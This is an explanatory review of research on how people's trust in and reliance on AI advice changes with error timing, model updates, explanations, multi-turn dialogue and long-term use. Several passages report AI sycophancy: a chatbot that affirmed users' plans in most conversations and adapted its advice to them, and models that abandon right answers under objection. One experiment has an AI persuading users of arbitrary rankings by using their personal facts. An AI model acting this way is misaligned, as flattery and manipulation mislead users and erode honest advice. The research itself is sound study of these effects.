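People see an AI's successes and failures one at a time, so two users can see the same number of errors in a different order. If the AI's accuracy never changes, the order should not affect their final beliefs, because under Bayes' rule these depend only on the prior, its strength, and the numbers of right and wrong answers.

Suppose a user initially believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, and she gives that belief as much weight as ten observed answers. She then sees 13 right answers and one wrong one. Her final estimate should be (8 + 13)/24, or 87.5%, whether the error came first or last.

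The order does affect how strongly she should react to the error when she sees it. An error on the first answer should lower her belief from 80% to 73%. An error on the last answer should lower it only from 91% to 87.5%, because by then she has more evidence that the AI is good. A person who forgives late errors more easily than early ones is therefore not necessarily biased.

Order matters more if the AI may have changed, because old answers are then a poorer guide to the next one. A user who followed the error-driven rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would end with a belief of 93% if the error came first and 85% if it came last, even though the 14 answers were the same. Giving a late error more weight makes sense if it might be the first sign of a fault. If the AI is stable, this caution keeps her estimate moving for no good reason.

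### One error, early or late

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images and an AI's verdict on each. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children from harmful content on social media. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or somewhere in between. The mistake was either severe or mild, as a separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand.

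Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when the AI made a severe error on the last image and 3.35 when it made a mild one. In the military setting, participants who saw a severe last error rated their trust more than 0.8 points lower on average than those who saw no mistakes. A mild last error did not measurably lower trust there, and average trust was slightly higher than among people who saw no mistakes. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one".

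Freel and colleagues conclude that severe late errors do the most harm, particularly when the stakes are high, but the evidence that stakes matter is thin. In the social media setting, trust was also lower after a severe last error, by 0.28 or 0.55 points depending on the comparison group, though neither difference was statistically significant. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the overall analysis found no significant difference between the two settings.

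The evidence on timing also has a gap. The paper lists significant differences between a severe last error and a mild error or no error, but none between a severe last error and a severe first one, which is the comparison that would isolate timing. Because people rated their trust only once, a low rating after a late error could mean either that late errors reduce trust more or that the AI had no chance to regain trust afterward.

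In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases, both before and after seeing an algorithm's advice on each. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

The two experiments can be reconciled if trust recovers within a few cases. A single rating at the end would then make late errors look worse, because the effect of early ones would have had time to fade. The results on reliance also fit the calculation above, in which a good record reduces the effect of a later error. Kahr and colleagues similarly suggest that people build up trust in a system that performs well and then tolerate occasional mistakes. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research with the same pattern, in which early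 mistakes reduced trust more than late ones, but gives no figures.

### When early experience becomes an anchor

Tolerating errors is useful if the AI still performs as well as before, but harmful if it has become worse. Patricia Kahr's 2025 dissertation at Eindhoven University of Technology, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, combines the experiment on error timing with other studies of repeated use, including interviews with logistics staff. Two of the experiments varied the AI's accuracy and the kind of explanation it gave over a series of legal decisions. In another, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed.

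Kahr concludes that people do not always adapt well to such changes. Some early experiences anchored their behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a time. They also grew more tolerant of a system's errors as they became familiar with it, and Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

Temporary over-reliance can arise without any bias in how people weigh evidence. Suppose an AI is right on 36 of its first 40 answers and then on 10 of the next 20. A user initially expects it to be right 80% of the time, gives that expectation the same weight as ten observed answers, and assumes that the AI never changes. She will estimate its accuracy at 88% after the first 40 answers and 77% after all 60. If she is right 70% of the time herself, she will still accept all the AI's answers, although it is now right only half the time. Her mistake is assuming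 that the AI is stable. To show that people cling to first impressions irrationally, researchers would have to show that people adapt more slowly than someone who allows for change.

People may also fail to notice a change. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online classify images, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Depending on the experiment, the images were abstract figures or pictures that might be real or fake. The advice became much less accurate in the middle of the session. Participants repeatedly rated their trust and distrust on seven-point scales. After the bad phase, trust rose and distrust fell, contrary to the researchers' expectation that trust would fall.

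Pareek and colleagues (2024) point out that improving an AI system's accuracy often fails to restore trust to its earlier level, and that it can only help if users know enough about the subject to notice the improvement.

### Algorithm aversion

An older, opposite worry is that people abandon a good system after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

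Losing some confidence in a model after seeing it make a mistake may be sensible, but choosing the less accurate forecaster after seeing the results of both is much harder to defend.

Later work suggests that the aversion is real but limited. People do not start out opposed to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI lost much of its influence after errors, but not all of it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose a forecaster only once, after watching the forecasts, so their result does not show how long the aversion would last. In the Eindhoven experiment, where people kept getting advice after the error, trust soon recovered.

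Giving people some control may also help. The Indiana research found that people who could adjust how much they depended on an AI's recommendations were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it.

Trust also depends on how a system explains its failure. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people encountered a hazard while working with a human or robot partner. All their ratings of the partner's trustworthiness recovered if it explained that it had failed to detect the hazard, but only their rating of its ability recovered if it explained that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. The results did not differ between human and robot partners, which is some evidence against the idea that people are always less forgiving of machines.

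### A run of confident mistakes

Trust may soon recover from one mistake, but several in a row can do more lasting damage. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and immediately found out the result. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

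Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong, so any answer with a confidence above 55% was right. One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70–100%, then 45 more normal answers.

The average bet was 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. The first group's judgements were also more accurate, at 89% compared with 78%. After the bad run, the first group earned 5.2 cents per question and the second earned about 4.0.

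Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the length of the bad run:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Accuracy, up to question 40 | Accuracy, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| **1** | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| **3** | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| **5** | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
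| **7** | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| **9** | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, which agrees with the quick recovery in the Eindhoven experiment. After a run of five errors, bets were still low more than 25 questions later, even though participants had become nearly as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who had not seen such a run.

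People were betting on their own judgement of the AI, and they could bet heavily that an answer was wrong. So although the researchers treat the size of the bet as a sign of trust in the AI, the low bets show that people had become less sure they could tell when it was right. This caution cost them money. Someone whose judgements are right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent she bets, so a bet of 5.3 cents earns her about 4.2 cents and the maximum bet would earn her 8. Even people who had seen no bad run bet well below the maximum, so ordinary dislike of risk explains part of the gap.

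Some lasting caution was also reasonable. An AI that is right 70% of the time should give five wrong answers in a row only about once in 400 sets of five, and its high-confidence answers had always been right until then. The obvious conclusion was that the AI had changed without warning and could change again. A user who drew that conclusion would need a long run of normal answers before betting as freely again. The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, so "lasting" here means for dozens of questions.

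Bets fell much less when the bad run showed underconfidence, with five right answers given at 10–40% confidence, although people still earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards. When all the confidently wrong answers were about either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and also by 0.53 cents on the other type.

### A better model and a worse team

The bad run in the betting game was an unannounced change for the worse. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues argued that an unannounced improvement can also hurt. They describe a doctor who has worked with an AI for a year and learned that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. A developer then replaces the AI with a version that is better on average but makes mistakes on different cases, so what the doctor has learned is out of date.

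Suppose she sees 50 elderly and 50 younger patients, and on her own she makes the right decision for 40 in each group. Version 1 of the AI is right for 48 of the elderly patients and 30 of the younger ones. She has learned this, so she accepts its advice on elderly patients and decides for herself on the younger ones. Version 2 is right for 36 of the elderly patients and 49 of the younger ones.

| Right decisions | Version 1 | Version 2, old habits | Version 2, new habits |
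|---|---|---|---|
| **50 elderly patients** | 48 (accepts advice) | 36 (accepts advice) | 40 (decides alone) |
| **50 younger patients** | 40 (decides alone) | 40 (decides alone) | 49 (accepts advice) |
| **Doctor and AI together** | 88 | 76 | 89 |
| **AI alone** | 78 | 85 | 85 |

The AI has improved from 78% to 85%, but the doctor's results with it have fallen from 88% to 76%, which is worse than if she had no AI at all. She now relies on it too much for elderly patients and too little for younger ones. A colleague who accepted all the advice from both versions would have improved from 78% to 85%. The upgrade hurts the doctor because she had learned when to trust version 1, and what she learned doesn't apply to version 2.

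She will also be slow to discover the problem. Suppose version 1 was right about 240 of the 250 elderly patients she saw with it. If she doesn't know about the upgrade and adds new cases to the old record, she will need 500 more elderly patients before her estimate falls to 80%, the point at which she should stop accepting the advice. If someone tells her that the AI has changed, and she counts the old record as only ten cases, she will need 20. Both figures assume that she learns the correct diagnosis every time. For younger patients she may never find out, because she no longer looks at the AI's advice.

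Bansal and colleagues propose that developers measure how compatible an update is with what users have learned. A simple score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

If version 2 is right on 64 of the 78 cases that version 1 got right, its compatibility is 64/78, or 82%. The researchers also add a term to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, so that mistakes on cases version 1 got right count for more. Developers can then see how much average accuracy they would have to give up to make an update more compatible.

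The simple score doesn't reflect how a particular user acts on the advice. If all 14 of version 2's new mistakes had been on younger patients, the score would have been the same, but the doctor would not have been affected because she ignores the advice on those patients. Even with a fully compatible update, she could miss out on improvements. Suppose a third version were right for 48 elderly and 49 younger patients, including all those that version 1 got right. Her old habits would still give 88 right decisions, no worse than before, but following all of the new version's advice would give 97.

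### Stating the limits at the outset

If people are slow to learn from experience where an AI fails, its developers could tell them at the start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person judged 15 outputs from a program that looks for skin cancer. An output consisted of a photograph, a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the areas of the photograph that had influenced the result.

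Participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, another had examples of confident outputs, a third had examples of unconfident outputs, and a fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and it showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's result even though the lesion was the same.

People who learned about this weakness trusted individual outputs more, rating their trust at 73% on average, compared with 67% for people who saw no examples. But people who saw one example of each kind, but not the weakness, averaged 71%, and the 2-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the increase may therefore come from knowing more about the program, whatever the information was. The introductions made no significant difference to answers on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers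 had allowed for people's earlier attitudes and knowledge.

To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the program's performance. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but participants never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also could not get their statistical models of calibration over time to work reliably.

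The paper also reports that the set of 15 cases a person received mattered far more than the introduction, accounting for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was. It interprets this as a sign that people noticed how good the outputs were. That is doubtful, because calibration here is the gap between a person's rating and the program's performance on their set. If everyone had given a rating of 70%, the gap would have differed between people whose program was 60% accurate and those whose program was 80% accurate, even if nobody had noticed how good the outputs were. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

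Participants rated the outputs but did not decide whether to follow them, so the experiment can't show whether learning about limits reduces over-reliance or under-reliance. Peters and Scharlau recorded decisions and tested a more general warning. They told some participants to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice critically, and gave others neutral instructions. The sceptical instruction made performance worse. A warning to doubt all the advice doesn't help people find the bad advice. The doctor in the example above would benefit greatly from being told that version 2 is weak on elderly patients, but no experiment described here tested a warning that specific.

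### Adjusting the assistant to the user's trust

An assistant could instead change how it presents its advice only when a user's trust becomes very low or very high. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with graduates answering two-option science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions. Each time, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. After every decision, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

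The standard version of the AI was right 71% of the time, about as often as the participants, who averaged 67% on the science questions and 74% on the diagnoses. Always accepting or always rejecting its answers would not have helped much. Yet doctors' reliance on the AI depended heavily on their last trust rating. When they disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they disagreed and it was right, they did not switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

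Srinivasan and Thomason tested four ways of responding to these ratings:

| What the assistant did | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave reasons for its answer** | Trust of 4 or less | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% |
| **Gave reasons its answer might be wrong** | Trust of 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| **Made people wait ten seconds after the advice** | Trust of 9 or 10 | Over-reliance fell |
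| **Displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice** | Trust of 4 or less | No clear improvement |

Both kinds of explanation also made final decisions more accurate when the assistant provided them, so they did not just replace one kind of error with the other. Giving explanations every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, perhaps because they saw many persuasive reasons for wrong answers.

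The forced pause reduced over-reliance without giving people any new information, so some of the benefit of the counter-explanations may come from making people stop and read. When trust was low, however, the "AI is thinking" message also delayed people but had no clear benefit, which suggests that the supporting explanations worked because of their content. But that delay came before people saw the advice, when they had nothing to reconsider.

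The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. When the explanations depended on the user's trust, under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy at these moments of low or high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

These comparisons have a weakness because the researchers randomly assigned people to the different assistants but did not randomly assign the moments of low trust. If explanations restore some people's trust, those people drop out of the low-trust figures, and the ones who remain may differ from the low-trust users of the ordinary assistant. The results for all disagreements, whatever the user's trust, avoid this problem and were mostly in the same direction, with smaller gains.

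The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every decision, which few would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead. Estimates from their best method correlated with the reported ratings at 0.51. None of their methods could reliably pick out moments of low or high trust, scoring at most 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment without false alarms. Dhuliawala and colleagues predicted bets more successfully, with an average error of about 2 cents, but their strongest predictor was the size of the person's previous bets. An ordinary assistant has no such direct measure of how sure its user is.

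Even a perfect measure of overall trust would miss some of the worst cases. The doctor with the upgraded AI trusts it completely on elderly patients and hardly at all on younger ones. If asked for a single rating, she might well answer 6 out of 10. An assistant that intervenes only at 4 or below and at 9 or above would then do nothing, although her trust is wrong for both groups. To help her, it would have to ask about each group separately and compare her answers with its own record for that group.

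## Back-and-forth on a single task

In most experiments so far, people could only accept or reject a finished piece of advice. Chatbot users can also object to an answer, ask for the reasoning behind it or supply a missing fact, and the chatbot may then change its answer. The answer they finally accept is partly their own work, which makes reliance harder to define.

### Scoring a repaired mistake

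Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out, and it answers 30 days. She objects that her lease mentions two months and pastes in the clause. The chatbot then correctly agrees that she must give two months' notice.

The tenant got the right answer and never acted on the wrong one, so the exchange was a success for her. As evidence about the chatbot, it counts as one failure and one repair. She deserves credit for noticing the problem, and the chatbot deserves some for reading the clause correctly. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any objection, it deserves very little credit, because it would have dropped a right answer just as readily.

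Over many tasks, scoring a different reply can reverse the diagnosis. Suppose an AI's first reply is right on 80 of 100 questions. A user challenges 16 of the 20 wrong replies, and the AI corrects 12. She also challenges 16 of the 80 right replies, and the AI changes 4 to wrong answers. She always accepts the AI's last reply, so she ends up with 88 right answers.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
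|---|---|---|
| **Scored against the first reply** | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| **Scored against the last reply** | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 88 (0%) |

She looks fairly discerning in the first row and completely credulous in the second. The four questions where the AI changed from a right answer to a wrong one count as under-reliance in the first row and over-reliance in the second.

Comparing her with other users helps to divide the credit. Someone who never challenged the AI would score 80. Someone who challenged every reply, and got the same response rates, would gain 15 corrections but lose 20 right answers, and score 75. The AI's readiness to revise its answers is therefore harmful by itself in this example, and the user gains 8 points only because she chooses well which replies to challenge. In general, for a user who accepts the last reply:

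final accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*wr* − *pvy*

Here *p* is the accuracy of the first reply. The user challenges a share *w* of wrong replies, and the AI corrects a share *r* of those. She challenges a share *v* of right replies, and the AI abandons a share *y* of those.

The case for dialogue is that it can raise *w* and *r*. A user can test an objection, split a task into parts she can check, or ask for evidence and find that it doesn't support the answer. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier fact-checking study in which wrong predictions misled people less when they could interact with the system.

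The case against back-and-forth is that a fluent AI can answer each objection persuasively whether or not it is right, which lowers *w*, and may give in to a user who is wrong, which raises *y*. Jones and colleagues found conversations more persuasive than static hints even when the AI was defending a falsehood. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites some earlier experiments in which dialogue improved appropriate reliance and others in which it led people to follow a wrong AI.

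### Asking an AI to explain itself

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately when they can question it about its reasons. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first answered alone, then saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

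One group saw only the prediction. Another could look up five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which features of the application mattered most or what change would reverse the prediction. A third group got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that steered them towards the features they had relied on themselves. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4.

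| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AI's answer when it was right** | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| **Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong** | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| **Average time, minutes** | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The first two rows are the measures called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Every kind of explanation made people much less likely to keep a correct answer. Much of that drop occurred with the dashboard, which involved no conversation. The two scripted chatbots were not significantly worse than the dashboard, but the GPT-4 version was. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although people in the GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the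 prediction.

The GPT-4 group also had the worst understanding of which features drove the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. On questionnaires, however, the groups did not differ significantly in their general trust in the AI or in how reliable they thought it was.

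The gap between 29% and 11% should be treated with some caution, because the researchers added the GPT-4 version as a follow-up to their preregistered experiment and each person saw only about three wrong predictions. Participants who spotted a flaw could also overrule the chatbot but could not get it to revise the prediction it was explaining, so the experiment is a better test of how dialogue persuades people than of how it helps correct errors.

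### Checking one step at a time

Splitting up a task should help if people can check the parts more easily than the whole. In the experiment by He, Hemmer and colleagues, 233 people judged ten factual claims using passages from Wikipedia. A language model had divided each claim into three smaller ones. For example, it divided a claim about an international trade agreement into the claims that the agreement is a treaty, that it extends the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. The AI's verdict on the whole claim was wrong for three of the ten claims.

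All participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, and a second also saw its verdict on each part. A third group made their own judgment of each part before seeing any of the AI's verdicts. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each passage was.

| Accuracy of final answers | Overall verdict only | AI's steps shown | Own steps first | Own steps and ratings |
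|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven claims the AI got right** | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| **Three claims the AI got wrong** | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| **All ten claims** | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |

The paper concludes that working through the steps can work better than one-step advice when the AI is misleading. This was clear on one of the three misleading claims, where 26% of the people who judged the parts were right, compared with 9% of those who saw only the overall verdict. On another claim, 15% of the first group were right, compared with 33% of the second, so the averages are the same. There is better evidence that judging the parts first helps more than seeing the AI's steps without first working through them. Showing people the AI's reasoning made wrong advice more convincing, and judging the parts first removed that effect.

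It also made people reject more correct advice. The largest drop, from 80% to 50%, was on a true three-part claim when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm one part. People may have treated missing evidence as evidence that the claim was false.

Among people who worked through the steps, the half who judged the steps more accurately got 70% of the claims right, and the other half got 58%. Some of that gap must reflect general skill at fact-checking, and even the better half only matched people who had seen only a verdict. Asking participants to rate the passages as well increased their mental load and lowered their accuracy further.

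### Advisers that give way and advisers that don't

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which people could talk freely to an adviser. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. After exclusions, the sample included 572 people, counting those who served as advisers.

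People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. But average donations did not differ measurably between the groups: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The data only weakly favour the conclusion that AI advice had no effect compared with no advice, by a ratio of about 2.4 to 1, so a modest effect remains possible.

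The effect may have been small partly because the AI mostly went along with people. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers put the donation decision to the AI directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to the person it was talking to.

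In the earlier formula, that is a sign of a high *y*. It matters little for a donation, which has no correct amount, but on a factual question the same habit would mean endorsing the user's mistake. The user might not object, since people who found their adviser more agreeable tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a person.

In a September 2026 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 240 people with some experience of investing ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to argue for that ranking throughout. Its recommendation therefore did not depend on the companies' merits, and agreeing with it was neither right nor wrong.

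For half of the participants, the AI linked its arguments to facts about them, such as their job, age, income and values. For an independently chosen half, it matched its style to their personality. Linking arguments to personal facts raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching style to personality had no reliable effect. Even with neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% changed their ranking.

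Those who heard the personalised arguments did not rate the AI as measurably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, but they did rate its influence higher, at 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46. However, people's ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company did not shift measurably more with personalisation. Personalisation may have reordered close preferences without changing how much people wanted to own the shares.

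Together with the donation experiment, this suggests that the effect of a conversation depends heavily on whether the AI sticks to a position. The comparison is loose because only one of the decisions involved real money.

### Handing over a question or weighing an answer

In all these experiments, people saw the AI's proposal before they decided. People can also delegate a task without seeing the answer first, as when someone lets an AI agent send an email unread. Judging an answer they have seen requires discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Delegating depends more on overall calibration because there is no answer to inspect, although people may know which topics the AI is good at.

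In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a 24-game quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team chose two agents per game. On opening questions, an agent could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams could respond by muting an agent for the rest of the game.

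A team that won an opening question earned a three-part bonus. For each part, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They saw answers even from agents they had muted, so a team that distrusted an agent's judgement about when to answer could still use its knowledge.

Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which together gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have given them. But teams chose the best moment to mute an agent only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted it too late, after it had made harmful mistakes, and in 18% they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average. These estimates rest on guesses, since nobody can know whether a player would have answered a question that an agent got wrong first.

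Teams did better when they could see the answers. On bonus parts, their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen agent's answers were right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. They replaced a right answer with an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9%.

Despite those low averages, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time when their wrong answer matched one agent's and the other agent was right. The same problem arises with an adviser who shares a user's mistakes. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. Confidence scores did little to settle disagreements because different agents' scores were not comparable.

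The teams also learned to pick the right agent when the two disagreed, doing so 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. These were skilled players working in groups on questions with definite answers, so a lone user asking for career advice can't expect the same improvement. The teams also discussed the answers with each other, not with the agents, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first.

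### An AI that gets less reliable as the conversation goes on

Each estimate of trust so far assumes that the AI performs equally well throughout a conversation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They gave 15 language models 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents, presenting each instruction both in full at the start and piece by piece through a simulated user.

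In one problem, a boy is making snowballs. The simulated user first asks how long he will need, then adds that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before hearing about the melting has to change its answer to five hours to be correct.

Every model did worse when the information came piece by piece, and performance was 39% lower on average. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording was not the main cause. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on it even after new information had made it wrong.

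Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentile scores. In the piecemeal conversations, the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. One good conversation is therefore weak evidence that the next will go well.

These simulated users only supplied more information and never challenged an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a model corrects a mistake when someone objects. The conversation also stopped as soon as the model answered correctly, which favoured the models.

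Newer models still have the problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers a repeat of the test by Laban's team, in which the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and to 10–20% for some models on Python tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions they could research in a collection of documents. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% and inconsistency between runs rose by 47%. The models that did best on complete questions did not reliably hold up best in conversation.

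Results from follow-up questions are harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the grading model had no access to evidence the agent had gathered earlier, which may have lowered the later scores. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Harder follow-up questions could explain some of that fall.

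Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. Whatever the cause, developers can reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer piecemeal requests as they would answer complete ones, which raised their performance on piecemeal requests to 92–100% of their performance on complete ones.

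### Judging a system by its first reply

A user who tests a chatbot with one well-written question learns how well it answers such questions. If she then works out a task with it over several messages, her estimate may be much too high. In the tests by Laban and Hayashi, GPT-4o scored 93.0% on four of the tasks when it had the full instruction and 59.1% when it received the same information in pieces. Trust that is perfectly calibrated for full instructions could therefore be 34 points too high when she gives the information in pieces.

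First replies can also exaggerate the difference between systems. In the medical test, Claude Haiku scored 72.3 on the first question and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.3, a gap of 21 points. By the third question, Haiku's lead had shrunk to less than 5 points, with scores of 47.3 and 42.6.

A user can recover some of the loss by repeating herself. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it achieved when it received the same information at the start, without its own earlier attempts in the conversation. A user who notices a long exchange going wrong may therefore do better to start a new one and put everything she has learned into the first message.

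A bad first reply can also mislead the tenant who asked about her notice period. She might conclude that the chatbot is useless on leases, although it read the clause correctly once she supplied it. To know when to rely on it, she would need to track how often its first answers are right, how often it corrects a wrong answer when she objects, and how often it gives up a right one. She could test the last by objecting to a few answers she knows are correct.

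## Reliance after weeks and months of real use

Hardly anyone keeps the kind of record the tenant would need, and researchers who study real use rarely have one either. They may know how people's trust changed over six months, or how often people let an AI act without approval, but not how accurate the AI was on those people's tasks.

Researchers can't tell whether a change in trust improved its calibration unless they know how often the AI was right. Suppose surveys show that a user expected an AI to be right 60% of the time in January and 75% of the time in June. If it was right 80% of the time throughout, her trust became better calibrated. If it was right 60% of the time throughout, she now trusts it too much. If an upgrade in the spring raised its accuracy from 60% to 75%, her trust may have been calibrated all along.

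### Ten days with a coding assistant

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students answered questions about trust before and after an 80-minute lecture in which they tried Copilot on a small task. They answered again after a 10-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

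| Change in trust | During the lecture | During the project |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose** | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| **Stayed the same** | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| **Fell** | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Even during the project, slightly more students gained trust than lost it. But of the 35 students whose trust rose during the lecture, 14 said it fell during the project.

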